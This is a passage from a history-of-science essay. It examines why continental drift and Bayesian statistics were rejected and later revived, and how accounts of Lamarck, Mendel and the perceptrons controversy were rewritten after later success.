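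Wegener's dates were wrong too. He believed northern Europe and Greenland had separated during the Quaternary, roughly the last two million years, and he matched ice-age glacial debris across the Atlantic. A critic called this matching "ludicrous". According to O'Hara, Wegener had misread a survey of twenty palaeontologists, most of whose data pointed to a break between Europe and North America in the Jurassic, more than 145 million years ago.

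Such a recent separation implied that Greenland was still moving quickly. Expeditions had measured the longitude of Sabine Island, off East Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906, and *Wegener Theory* (Manchester Guardian) reports that Wegener used the results to calculate a westward drift of about 30 metres a year. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (J.W.W., 1939) quotes the director of the Danish Geodetic Survey, who put Wegener's figure at about 20 metres and blamed primitive instruments. His staff had measured the longitude of a pillar on Greenland's west coast in 1927 and 1936 and found practically no change. The European Geosciences Union (EGU, 2020) gives the accepted modern rate as three centimetres a year at most, so Wegener's 30 metres was about a thousand times too high.

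The Danish measurements refuted Wegener's rate but could not test whether Greenland was moving at all. Astronomers found the pillar's local time by timing stars. At 20 metres a year, the pillar would have moved 180 metres in nine years, changing its local time by almost a second. At three centimetres a year, it would have moved 27 centimetres, changing its local time by little more than a thousandth of a second, which astronomers of the day could not detect.

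At a symposium of petroleum geologists in New York in 1926, seven American participants opposed drift and one supported it. Some of their objections were weaker than those about forces and dates. For example, Charles Schuchert of Yale moved plasticine continents around a globe and found that closing the Atlantic opened a gap between Alaska and Siberia. Wegener replied that the gap disappears if North America rotates instead of sliding sideways. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common view that the symposium papers justified rejecting every form of drift. This seems right, since continents could have moved even if Wegener's forces, his dates for the Atlantic and his speed for Greenland were all wrong.

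### Why most geologists stayed unconvinced

Oreskes rejects the usual textbook explanation that drift failed because it had no mechanism. CUNY's *Wegener and the Continental Drift Hypothesis Issues*, for example, calls the lack of a mechanism Wegener's greatest problem in the eyes of his colleagues. Oreskes describes an energetic international debate among geologists about possible mechanisms. Daly suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish physicist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the rock beneath continents and frees them to move.

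The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern view in a January 1928 lecture, which he later published at length. He proposed that radioactive elements heat the mantle, the thick layer of rock under the crust, until it slowly circulates. In his model, hot rock rises beneath a continent, spreads sideways and pulls the continent apart, and new ocean floor forms in the gap. Where currents meet and turn down, they compress the crust into mountains, and some of the crust changes into a denser rock that sinks. Holmes estimated that continents move about 5 centimetres a year. The material beneath would carry them along, so they would not have to plough through a rigid ocean floor, and the Earth's internal heat would supply the energy.

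But Holmes had no direct evidence for the currents. He called his treatment "almost entirely qualitative" and asked for a proper physical analysis. Jeffreys complained that nobody could evaluate convection models because they did not specify how the rock deforms. By about 1930, drift had a possible mechanism that no one had tested. O'Hara notes that geologists had accepted ice ages and the huge displaced rock sheets of the Alps without knowing what caused them. A missing cause is less damaging to a theory than a conflict with physics, and Holmes had offered a way to remove the conflict. American opinion still hardly changed, which suggests that the lack of an accepted mechanism was not the only obstacle.

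In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes argues that the theory seemed to violate the basic standards of American geology. Her shorter account names three commitments:

- **Method.** Many American geologists thought a scientist should collect observations and weigh several hypotheses against them. Wegener stated his theory first and then gathered evidence for it, which looked to them like advocacy.
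- **Isostasy.** American surveyors had predicted gravity accurately across the United States by assuming that differences in the density of the crust, not its thickness, hold mountains up. Drift would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in places, contrary to a model that had worked well.
- **Uniformity.** Geologists interpreted the past by comparing it with the present, for example by inferring a tropical climate from tropical-looking fossils. If the arrangement of land and sea could change completely, this inference became less secure.

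O'Hara offers a simpler explanation, that most of the good evidence was in the southern hemisphere, where few Americans had worked. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* makes the same point. The geologist Milsom criticises Oreskes for ignoring the quality of the data and how few marine geologists there were just after the Second World War. *Styles of Thought* (Pellegrini, 2019) reports another account, in which scientists also had difficulty testing drift rigorously with the techniques they had.

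Geography helps explain who supported the theory. Alexander du Toit, a South African who had mapped rocks in the field for nearly seventeen years, went to South America in 1923 to test Wegener's claims. Over five months in Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina, he found so many similarities with South Africa that he came out in favour of drift. He published a wider synthesis, *Our Wandering Continents*, in 1937. In Switzerland, Émile Argand used drift to explain the Alps as the result of a collision between Africa and Europe. Most American geologists never took up the theory, but it always had some capable supporters elsewhere.

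But unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. The Carnegie Institution of Washington had paid for du Toit's journey, with Daly's help, and published his results in 1927, so Americans could read about the southern evidence without travelling to see it. In the early 1930s Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford explained the fossils without drift, by proposing that narrow isthmuses had risen between continents and later sunk. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these isthmuses was the fossils they were meant to explain, yet American geologists widely accepted them. People who had criticised Wegener for selecting evidence to suit a theory should have objected. In 1944 Willis called drift a fairy tale, and according to the EGU, older geologists warned newcomers that an interest in it would ruin their careers.

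### Magnetism in old rocks

The new evidence of the 1950s came from a different kind of measurement. When lava cools below about 600 °C, its iron-rich minerals lock in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, so the angle at which a rock's magnetism dips below the horizontal, *I*, reveals the latitude at which the rock formed, θ:

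tan θ = ½ tan *I*

A dip of 49 degrees, for example, corresponds to a latitude of about 30 degrees.

The direction of the magnetism also shows where the magnetic pole lay. Rocks of different ages from one continent trace a path of apparent pole positions, which could mean that either the pole or the continent moved. But the Earth has only one north magnetic pole at a time, so if rocks of the same age from Europe and North America point to different poles, the continents must have moved relative to each other.

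Keith Runcorn, who worked at Cambridge and later Newcastle, published such a comparison in 1956. His former student Philip Dubois found that the European and North American paths were about as far apart as the opening of the Atlantic would make them. Studies of Indian lavas implied that India had moved 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres north.

Sceptics had some reason to distrust these results. Morley writes in *The Zebra Pattern* that he collected and cut about 300 cubes of Canadian rock in 1951, then found that banging them on a table could change the direction of their magnetism by as much as 90 degrees. By 1955 John Graham of the Carnegie Institution had shown him how to remove the unstable magnetism and leave the original direction, by exposing each sample to an alternating magnetic field and gradually reducing the field to zero. But the polar paths still disagreed for older rocks. In 1960 the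 geophysicists Allan Cox and Richard Doell thought that a rapidly changing magnetic field might explain the data better than drift.

Jeffreys never accepted the magnetic evidence. Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020) compares successive editions of his textbook and finds that he dismissed the magnetic studies as full of errors in 1959 and left his discussion of drift almost unchanged in 1970. His distrust was reasonable when Morley was banging rocks on a table, but much less so by 1970, when geologists had separate magnetic evidence from the sea floor.

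### Stripes on the sea floor

Around 1960 the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz revived the idea that currents in the mantle move the Earth's surface. They proposed that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, the long undersea mountain chains, and hardens into new sea floor. The floor then moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the mantle. This process, called sea-floor spreading, avoids Wegener's problem because continents travel with the moving material instead of pushing through it.

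In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a magnetic map of the north-eastern Pacific, made with an instrument towed behind a ship. It showed parallel bands of stronger and weaker magnetism, some of them 1,000 kilometres long. Mason and Raff admitted that they could not explain the pattern, which matched neither the shape of the sea floor nor variations in gravity.

Lawrence Morley of the Geological Survey of Canada saw that sea-floor spreading would produce such bands if the Earth's magnetic field had repeatedly reversed, so that north and south changed places:

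1. Molten rock rises at the ridge, cools and records the direction of the field at that time.
2. The new rock splits along the ridge, and half of it moves away on each side.
3. After the field reverses, the next rock to form records the opposite direction.
4. A ship passing over rock that matches today's field measures a slightly stronger total field. Over reversed rock, it measures a weaker one.

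If the two sides spread equally fast, the bands on one side of the ridge should mirror those on the other. Their widths should also be proportional to the time between reversals, which geologists could estimate independently by dating lava on land.

Morley roughly estimated the speed by assuming one reversal every half a million years, so that a pair of bands represented a million years. A pair was about 35 kilometres wide, which gives 3.5 centimetres a year, close to Holmes's estimate and far below Wegener's for Greenland.

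Morley sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963, and two months later the journal replied that it had no room. He then tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which rejected the paper in late August. The referee supposed the idea was interesting but thought it more suitable for discussion over martinis. *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (Morley, 1986) mentions a cocktail party instead of martinis, so Morley may have been quoting from memory. On 7 September *Nature* published the same explanation by Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge, who had reached it independently.

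The referee had no good reason to be so dismissive, because Morley's paper gave a numerical estimate and proposed dating rocks at widely spaced points on the Pacific floor to improve it. Morley lost much of the credit because of the rejections, but they set geology back only about seven months. ISED's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*, a Canadian government account, says the Vine and Matthews paper won wide acceptance, but Vine later told Morley that it was not well received at first.

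Better data settled the matter in 1966, when Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic profiles that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. The patterns on the two sides of the ridge closely mirrored each other. They also matched the reversals of the past 3.4 million years known from lava on land, if the sea floor had moved away from the ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year on each side. Geologists at the time dated the most recent reversal to about 700,000 years ago, so the first boundary between magnetic bands should lie about 32 kilometres from the centre of the ridge. A survey south-west of Iceland found the same sequence in narrower bands, as expected at a ridge that spreads more slowly. A shifting pole or unstable minerals could hardly have produced this agreement between separate oceans and lava on land.

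By 1968 geophysicists had described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid moving plates that carry both continents and ocean floor. A few opponents held out, and Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* mentions American critics who were still citing Jeffreys against mantle convection in 1974.

### How much of the delay was avoidable

Critics in the 1920s were right to reject the forces Wegener proposed, his dates for the opening of the North Atlantic and his estimate of how fast Greenland was moving. They were also reasonable not to accept drift as established, though whether it deserved more work is a separate question. Willis and others were wrong, even by what was known then, to treat the whole idea as absurd and to prefer isthmuses for which they had no independent evidence.

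Most of the delay came from missing data. The test that convinced most geologists required a sensitive magnetometer that a ship could tow. Gulf Oil's research laboratory had developed such an instrument for aircraft shortly before the Second World War, and the US Navy used it to detect submarines. Morley thought plate tectonics would not have developed without it. The test also required years of ocean surveys and reliable dates for magnetic reversals, which geologists obtained only in the 1960s. Even if geologists had been more sympathetic to Wegener in 1926, they could not have obtained this data quickly.

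The measurements on land might have come sooner. The Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton proposed using magnetism in rocks to test drift in 1926, but nobody did so until the 1950s. A suitable laboratory magnetometer existed by 1938, though the war would have interrupted the work. If more geologists had regarded drift as an open question, they might have had persuasive magnetic evidence about ten years earlier. Some geologists also refused to reconsider after the polar paths appeared in the late 1950s. Altogether, unwillingness to consider drift probably accounts for ten to fifteen of the fifty-odd years between Wegener's lecture and the *Eltanin* profiles.

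## The decline and return of Bayesian statistics

Nineteenth-century scientists routinely used Bayesian methods, which they called inverse probability because using them meant reasoning backwards from data to causes. Most statisticians gave the methods up in the 1920s and 1930s, but Harold Jeffreys, who never accepted continental drift, was one of the few people who kept defending them. The methods never disappeared, and they became popular again from about 1990. Geologists eventually settled the argument over drift by measurement, but statisticians have never refuted either side of theirs, and they still use both the Bayesian methods and the ones that displaced them.

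### Bayes' theorem

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, solved a special case of the problem in an essay published in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a more general version from 1774, at first without knowing of Bayes's essay. For a hypothesis H and data D, the modern form of the theorem is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has seen the data. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and P(H | D) is the *posterior*, the updated probability of the hypothesis.

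Suppose 30 per cent of patients recover from an illness without treatment, and a new drug, if it works, raises this to 60 per cent. One in five earlier drugs of this kind worked. Three of the first four patients given the drug recover.

| | The drug works | The drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood of 3 recoveries in 4 | 0.346 | 0.076 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.069 | 0.060 |
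| Posterior (each product divided by their sum) | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The probability that the drug works has risen from 20 to 53 per cent, and 53 per cent becomes the prior for the next patients. Someone who had started at 50 per cent would now be at 82 per cent. Statisticians accepted this arithmetic but disagreed about where the prior should come from when there is no record of similar drugs.

### The trouble with a flat prior

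Laplace answered by treating all possible values as equally probable. If nothing is known about the recovery rate *p*, this gives a flat prior, which spreads the probability evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that *p* is below one half is then one half.

But a doctor who knows nothing about *p* also knows nothing about *p*², the chance that two patients will both recover. With a flat prior on *p*², the probability that *p*² is below one quarter is one quarter. Since *p*² is below one quarter exactly when *p* is below one half, the probability that *p* is below one half is also one quarter. With a flat prior on *p*, it was one half. The same ignorance therefore gives two different priors, which can lead to different conclusions. If one of four patients recovers, the average of the posterior for *p* is 33 per cent with the first prior, flat on *p*, and 43 per cent with the second, flat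 on *p*².

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher made this objection famous in 1922, but *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022) recounts that the German physiologist Johannes von Kries had raised it earlier. Von Kries pointed out that a flat prior on a substance's specific weight is not flat on its specific volume, which is the reciprocal.

One reply is that the choice of prior hardly matters with enough data. If 100 patients in 400 recover, the two priors give 25.1 and 25.3 per cent. Fisher objected in 1934 that if the prior makes no difference, it should be possible to draw conclusions without one. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, quotes an answer that the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage recorded for a colleague in 1957. Savage said that how quickly a prior stops mattering depends on the prior. He said he was so sure that extrasensory perception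 does not exist that it would take an enormous amount of data to change his mind.

Another reply is that Bayes's own argument escapes the objection. *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem* (Aldrich, 2008) reports that A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler both think so. Bayes took ignorance to mean that every possible number of successes is equally probable. With a flat prior on *p*, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 recoveries among two patients are one third each, but with a flat prior on *p*² they are one sixth, one third and one half, which favours recovery. This is a good defence of the flat prior for an unknown chance, but it doesn't help with von Kries's example, where there are no successes to count.

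### What Fisher and Neyman offered instead

Fisher learned inverse probability as a student, and later admitted relying on it in his first paper, in 1912. By 1925 he was writing that it "must be wholly rejected". He was so vehement partly because of a quarrel with Karl Pearson, then the leading statistician in England. In 1917 Pearson co-wrote a paper that criticised Fisher for using a flat prior. Fisher denied having used one, and Pearson refused to publish his reply. But *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* concludes that Fisher opposed inverse probability ultimately on principle.

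An objection alone would not have displaced inverse probability. The Harvard mathematician Julian Coolidge wrote that people used Bayes's formula "with a sigh", because they had nothing else. Fisher provided two alternatives that need no prior. His method of maximum likelihood picks the value that makes the data most probable, which for three recoveries in four is a rate of 75 per cent. His significance tests start by assuming that the drug does nothing. If 30 per cent of patients recover anyway, three or more out of four will do so about 8 per cent of the time. That is above the customary limit of 5 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. However, the 8 per cent is not the probability that the drug is useless, which was 47 per cent in the Bayesian calculation.

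Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, thought Fisher's tests lacked mathematical detail. They developed rules for testing hypotheses with known long-run error rates, and Neyman developed confidence intervals. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to fail at any moment, at an unknown average rate of θ failures a year, and lasts T years. Whatever θ is, θT is below 3 for 95 per cent of such lamps. Someone who always concludes that θ is below 3/T will therefore be right 95 per cent of the time. If a lamp lasts two years, they would conclude that θ is below 1.5.

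Fisher had published an argument of this kind in 1930 and called it fiducial. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, finds the original version virtually indistinguishable from Neyman's. The two men later quarrelled over what the 95 per cent meant. Neyman took it to be how often the procedure succeeds, not the probability that θ lies in one particular interval. Fisher came to think that his argument gave probabilities for θ, but few statisticians accepted this. A mixture of Fisher's methods and Neyman and Pearson's, later called frequentist, replaced inverse probability.

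### Dating the eclipse

Fisher credited the decline of inverse probability in the later nineteenth century to its critics George Boole, John Venn and George Chrystal. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, checked their writings and others of the period and concluded instead that inverse methods, at least in modified form, remained respectable in theory until the 1920s, when Fisher and then Neyman eclipsed them for the next quarter of a century.

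Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, supports Zabell's starting date. Critics attacked flat priors throughout the nineteenth century, but practising statisticians still used inverse probability because nobody had offered a systematic alternative. Cambridge was still teaching inverse probability as part of statistics when Fisher began studying the subject there in 1909, which is evidence against his account of the history.

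The end of this period of neglect is harder to date. A quarter of a century from the mid-1920s would put it at about 1950, but Stigler says Bayesian statistics suffered from "benign neglect" in the 1950s, with Savage almost alone in advocating it for much of the decade. Fienberg writes that American statistics departments remained mainly frequentist for several decades after that. Bayesian theory therefore had few serious advocates from the 1920s to the 1950s, and Bayesians were a minority for a generation longer.

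Statisticians had good reason to adopt the new methods, which gave usable answers without an arbitrary prior, and to stop using the flat prior as a general expression of ignorance. But rejecting inverse probability altogether was a mistake even at the time. Fisher's objection applies to priors meant to express ignorance, not to a prior taken from the record of similar drugs. Karl Pearson had already argued that priors should draw on past experience, and Fisher conceded in 1956 that valid priors sometimes exist.

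### Where the method survived

Jeffreys began defending probability as a degree of reasonable belief in 1919, in work with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. He argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s and published *Theory of Probability* in 1939. He also looked for priors that would stay consistent under a change of scale. For a positive quantity such as σ, the spread of a set of measurements, he made the prior proportional to 1/σ. This gives the range from 1 to 2 the same weight as the range from 2 to 4. Applied to σ², the same rule gives equal weight to the corresponding ranges, 1 to 4 and 4 to 16. The rule therefore answers Fisher's objection for changes from σ to its powers, though the weights add up to infinity and so are not strictly probabilities. A French author, Ernest Lhoste, had published much the same rule in an artillery journal in 1923. Few people listened to Jeffreys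 either. Dennis Lindley, later a leading Bayesian, remembered about six people at his Cambridge lectures after the war.

Insurance actuaries had a practical reason to combine old and new information. Two years of claims is too short a record for setting a customer's premium, so an insurer combines it with the record of similar customers. In 1950 the actuary Arthur Bailey linked this practice, called credibility theory, to Laplace's version of Bayes' theorem.

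At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing used the theorem in terms of odds to judge hypotheses as evidence arrived piece by piece. In the drug example, the prior odds that the drug works are 1 to 4. A recovery is twice as probable if the drug works, so each recovery doubles the odds, while each failure to recover multiplies them by 4/7. Three recoveries and one failure bring the odds to 8 to 7, which is the same 53 per cent. Turing worked with the logarithms of these factors so that he could add them. His assistant I. J. Good once asked him whether this was Bayes' theorem, and Turing said he supposed so. In the United States, Abraham Wald's group developed essentially the same sequential test without relying on Bayes' theorem.

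### The revival under de Finetti and Savage

In Italy in the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti gave the prior a different justification. Suppose someone thinks the order of recoveries and failures among patients carries no information, however many patients there are. De Finetti proved that this person must reason as if there were an unknown recovery rate with a prior distribution. The prior describes the person's opinion, so it needs neither a physical cause nor a rule for expressing ignorance.

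Savage built on this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from axioms about consistent choice and showed that anyone who obeys them acts as if assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world and choosing the action with the highest expected value. Savage was not yet a committed Bayesian, and in the second half of the book he tried to justify frequentist methods from the same axioms. He later recognised that this could not work. Robert Schlaifer, a classical historian whom Harvard Business School had asked to teach statistics, read Fisher, Neyman and Pearson and decided that they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to decide under uncertainty. He worked out Bayesian decision theory independently, then developed it with Howard Raiffa.

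De Finetti and Savage avoided the flat-prior objection by giving up the claim that one prior is right for everybody. But this meant that two people could draw different conclusions from the same data. In 1962 the statistician Irwin Bross complained that such ideas were no use for scientific reporting and that Bayesians wanted to turn the clock back 150 years. This was a serious objection, and some Bayesians who shared the worry continued Jeffreys's search for objective priors.

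Other objections were weaker. In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper described someone who gives a coin a one-half probability of landing heads, both before any tosses and after a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails. He concluded that in Bayesian terms the million tosses were irrelevant. Savage wrote to him that they change the probability of getting heads twice in a row. After the million tosses, that probability is about one quarter. Before any tosses, it is one third under a flat prior, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Popper reprinted his example in 1959 essentially unchanged.

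### Computation and Markov chain Monte Carlo

Bayesian calculations were also often impractical, because the denominator P(D) requires adding up prior times likelihood over every possible combination of unknown values. This is easy with one unknown, but a study of a drug in 20 hospitals might have 22: a recovery rate for each hospital, plus the average and spread of those rates. Trying 100 values of each would take 10⁴⁴ calculations. Mathematical shortcuts existed only for certain priors.

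Large Bayesian analyses were therefore rare. In 1959 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace began using word counts to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. The project took years and a great deal of computing. From 1962 John Tukey's team used a closely related method to forecast American elections for NBC, but Tukey would not let them publish it.

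Markov chain Monte Carlo removed the obstacle by drawing random samples from the posterior instead of calculating it in full. In outline, for three recoveries in four and a flat prior, where prior times likelihood is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*):

1. Start from any value, such as *p* = 0.5, where the expression equals 0.063.
2. Propose a random move to another value, such as 0.7, where it equals 0.103.
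3. If the new figure is higher, accept the move. If it is lower, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two figures. A move back from 0.7 to 0.5 would succeed 61 per cent of the time.
4. Record the current value, whether or not it has changed, and repeat thousands of times. Discard the early values, which depend on the starting point.

In the long run, the share of recorded values in any range matches the posterior probability of that range. The method uses only the ratio of two figures, so P(D) cancels out and nobody has to calculate it. Here about 97 per cent of the values would be above 0.3, much higher than the earlier 53 per cent, because the flat prior gives no special weight to the possibility that the drug does nothing.

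Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published this procedure in 1953 for problems in physics, and Fienberg finds little or no Bayesian thinking in their paper. In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed statisticians how to apply sampling to a wide range of ordinary Bayesian models. They emphasized the Gibbs sampler, a version that draws a new value for one unknown at a time. Each draw is usually simple, even when the whole problem is complicated. In the hospital study, the sampler would draw a new rate for the first hospital given the current values of everything else, then for the second, and so on through all 22 unknowns before starting again.

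As with neural networks, slow computers explain only part of the delay. W. K. Hastings described a general form of Metropolis's method in a leading statistics journal in 1970, but few Bayesians used it for almost twenty years. If Bayesian statistics had been more popular, someone might have seen sooner how useful the method was for Bayesian problems. But without cheap computers, most statisticians could not have used the method on large problems.

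### Two schools in use

Medical regulators now accept both approaches. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on drug trials that rely on Bayesian analysis for their main conclusions. The guidance describes the usual frequentist standard, under which a trial has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of declaring a benefit that doesn't exist. A Bayesian trial can instead succeed if there is a high enough posterior probability, for example above 98 per cent, that the benefit exceeds a chosen minimum.

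Bayesian methods appeal to researchers mainly because they can use earlier evidence. Rebyota, a treatment that prevents recurrent *C. difficile* infection of the gut, won approval in 2022 after an analysis that combined data from its final trial and an earlier one. In trials on children, where patients are scarce, researchers can also use results from adults. If the earlier patients may differ from the new ones, the analyst can give them less weight, for example by counting each earlier patient as half a patient.

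Bayesian methods have not replaced frequentist ones. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), companies have used them mainly in early or exploratory studies and only rarely in large final-stage trials, although international guidelines have permitted them since 1998. The FDA allows a compromise in which a company sets its Bayesian threshold for success so that the trial still meets the frequentist error rate. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports the biostatistician Frank Harrell's objection that this compromise confuses two different questions.

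Harrell is right that the two schools answer different questions. A frequentist calculates how often a useless drug would do as well as the tested drug did, and a Bayesian calculates how probable it is that the drug works, given a prior. Both calculations can be correct for the same trial, which is why neither school has refuted the other and no trial result could. The old objection to flat priors still stands. The FDA warns companies that a prior meant to be uninformative can imply an unintended opinion once someone transforms the quantity it describes.

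## Partial vindication and the rewriting of history

Later scientists accepted some parts of Rosenblatt's and Wegener's ideas and rejected or replaced others, though people often say that both men were right all along. Nobody now expects a single trained layer of threshold units to see and speak, and no geologist thinks that tides drag continents through the sea floor. To judge how far an idea was vindicated, a historian has to divide it into parts. Most scientific ideas include a claim (what supporters say is true), a mechanism (how they think it works), a method (how they study or apply it) and a question (the problem they want to solve).

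Part of an idea counts as vindicated if the idea's supporters held it, the field rejected or dropped it, and later evidence or results led the field to accept it. This excludes anything both sides believed throughout, such as the rough match between the coasts of Africa and South America, which Wegener's critics could see too. A question can't be true or false, so when a field returns to one, this shows only that people again think it is worth asking. That is the weakest kind of vindication.

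| | Neural networks | Continental drift | Bayesian statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Returned: networks of simple units can learn to recognise things from examples | Returned: continents have moved apart. Wrong: Wegener's date for the North Atlantic and his speed for Greenland | Returned, though not for all statisticians: a probability can express belief in a hypothesis |
| **Mechanism** | Replaced: many trained layers of smooth units instead of one layer of threshold units | Wrong: tidal and equatorial forces. Replaced: continents travel on moving plates | Mostly replaced: priors from earlier data or personal judgement instead of flat priors |
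| **Method** | Returned in extended form: correcting weights after errors | Returned as supporting evidence: matching rocks, fossils and climates. Wrong: the early Greenland longitudes | Returned: Bayes' theorem, now with computer sampling |
| **Question** | Returned: how to train the earlier layers | Returned: how the continents reached their present positions | Returned: how probable a hypothesis is, given the data |

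A statistical method has no physical mechanism, so the table uses the source of the prior as the nearest equivalent. According to Olazaran, the revived neural network method came directly from an earlier one, because Rumelhart's group developed backpropagation by generalising Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule.

None of the three mechanisms survived intact, and in each case the critics' most effective attacks were on the mechanism. Where the critics were wrong, they had rejected the claim along with the mechanism.

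### Lamarck and epigenetics

In 1809 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that animals change by using or not using their organs, and that their offspring inherit the changes. In his best-known example, giraffes acquired long necks by stretching for leaves over many generations. Biologists now know that chemical marks on DNA affect which genes are active, and that parents sometimes pass these marks on without a change in the DNA sequence. Popular articles sometimes present research on such effects, part of the field of epigenetics, as Lamarck's vindication.

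Epigenetic inheritance bears only a thin resemblance to Lamarck's theory. Mammals erase most epigenetic marks between generations, although some marks in plants last much longer. The marks can respond to diet or stress, but nobody has shown that an animal's efforts to stretch its neck produce marks that give its descendants longer necks, so Lamarck's mechanism remains unsupported. Offspring do sometimes inherit a change their parents acquired, as Lamarck claimed, but many other naturalists believed that too. *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) describes Darwin's own version, in which parts of the body throw off particles that enter the germ cells and carry acquired changes with them. If epigenetics vindicates Lamarck at all, it vindicates Darwin about as much.

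### What Mendel discovered

Gregor Mendel is a harder case because historians disagree about what his idea was. Between 1856 and 1861 he raised some 10,000 pea plants. He crossed varieties that differed in a trait, such as round or wrinkled seeds, and let the hybrids fertilise themselves. In the next generation, one form outnumbered the other by about three to one. Geneticists explain this ratio by saying that each plant has two copies of a gene and passes on one at random. A hybrid has one copy of each version, A and a, so its offspring are AA, Aa and aa in the proportions 1:2:1. If a single A is enough to make the seeds round, three quarters of the offspring have round seeds.

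Stent credited Mendel with discovering the gene, but Olby (1997), in *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, argues that Mendel had no such concept. Mendel wrote the three classes of a hybrid's offspring as A, 2Aa and a, using one letter for pure-breeding plants where a geneticist would use two. He also wrote that only "differing elements" exclude one another when a hybrid forms its germ cells. If like elements stayed together, a pure-breeding plant with two of them would put both into every germ cell. Its offspring would have four, and the next generation eight. Olby concludes that Mendel cannot have been thinking of a fixed pair of elements for each trait. Some geneticists reply that the single letters were an abbreviation, which could explain the notation but not the remark about differing elements.

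Olby still credits Mendel with the method of following pairs of contrasting traits and looking for simple ratios. Others had similar counts but missed the pattern. Darwin counted 88 normal and 37 abnormal snapdragons among the offspring of hybrids, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. In 1899 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries reported 3,167 yellow and 1,092 white maize seeds, or 2.9 to 1. Chance could easily produce both counts if the true ratio were 3 to 1. Darwin saw competing hereditary tendencies in his figures, and de Vries remarked only that the hybrids could reproduce both parental types.

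Brannigan argues that Mendel was studying whether crossing could produce new species, and that his contemporaries read him that way. In 1881 the botanist W. O. Focke cited the pea experiments 15 times, but thought they showed much the same as earlier work on hybrids. Mendel became a founder only in 1900. That spring de Vries published the ratios in a short paper that did not mention Mendel. Carl Correns, a German botanist with similar results, received it on 21 April and by the next evening had his own paper ready, which called the finding "Mendel's Law". Brannigan thinks this name softened Correns's loss of priority by implying that de Vries had not been first either. That may be so, but Correns had read Mendel the previous winter and would have had to cite him anyway.

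Olby and Brannigan have critics. *Gregor Mendel and the theory of species multiplication* disputes the view that Mendel was mainly interested in new species. It traces this view to Olby's assumption that Mendel used an unusually strict definition of a pea species, a definition Mendel mentioned only as a hypothetical. Mueller-Wille (2018) objects to the idea that scientists invented a founder and historians exposed the myth, because scientists have also disagreed about whether Mendel made a breakthrough.

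Even if Olby and Brannigan are right, later work confirmed Mendel's method, his ratios and his claim that differing elements separate in the germ cells. The idea of paired genes came later, and Mendel may have been asking a different question than the people who made him famous were.

### How success changes the record

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised fellow historians who judged people in the past by their contribution to the present. These historians sided with the eventual winners and made the outcome look natural. Olby warns that scientists do the same when they write about their own disciplines. Michael Foster, for example, helped separate physiology from anatomy in nineteenth-century Britain, then wrote a history that traced physiology back to the great anatomists of the sixteenth century.

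Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought textbooks have this effect on whole fields. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, he wrote that textbooks "have to be rewritten in the aftermath of each scientific revolution". The new books present earlier scientists as having worked on today's problems by today's standards. Even reprints of original papers can mislead. Olby points out that a standard collection of classic genetics papers leaves out the last section of Mendel's paper, in which he interpreted the experiments of earlier hybridists. A student who reads only the reprint misses one of the best clues to the tradition Mendel worked in.

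Stories of neglect are appealing. Gliboff notes that the usual account of Mendel makes his rediscoverers look unusually open-minded and reassures readers that science gives credit in the end. He adds that the rediscoverers knew little about Mendel's circumstances, so they could reasonably have believed that he was isolated.

*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) finds that the first official history of neural networks came from the success of symbolic AI. According to that history, Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, AI researchers rewrote the history a second time.

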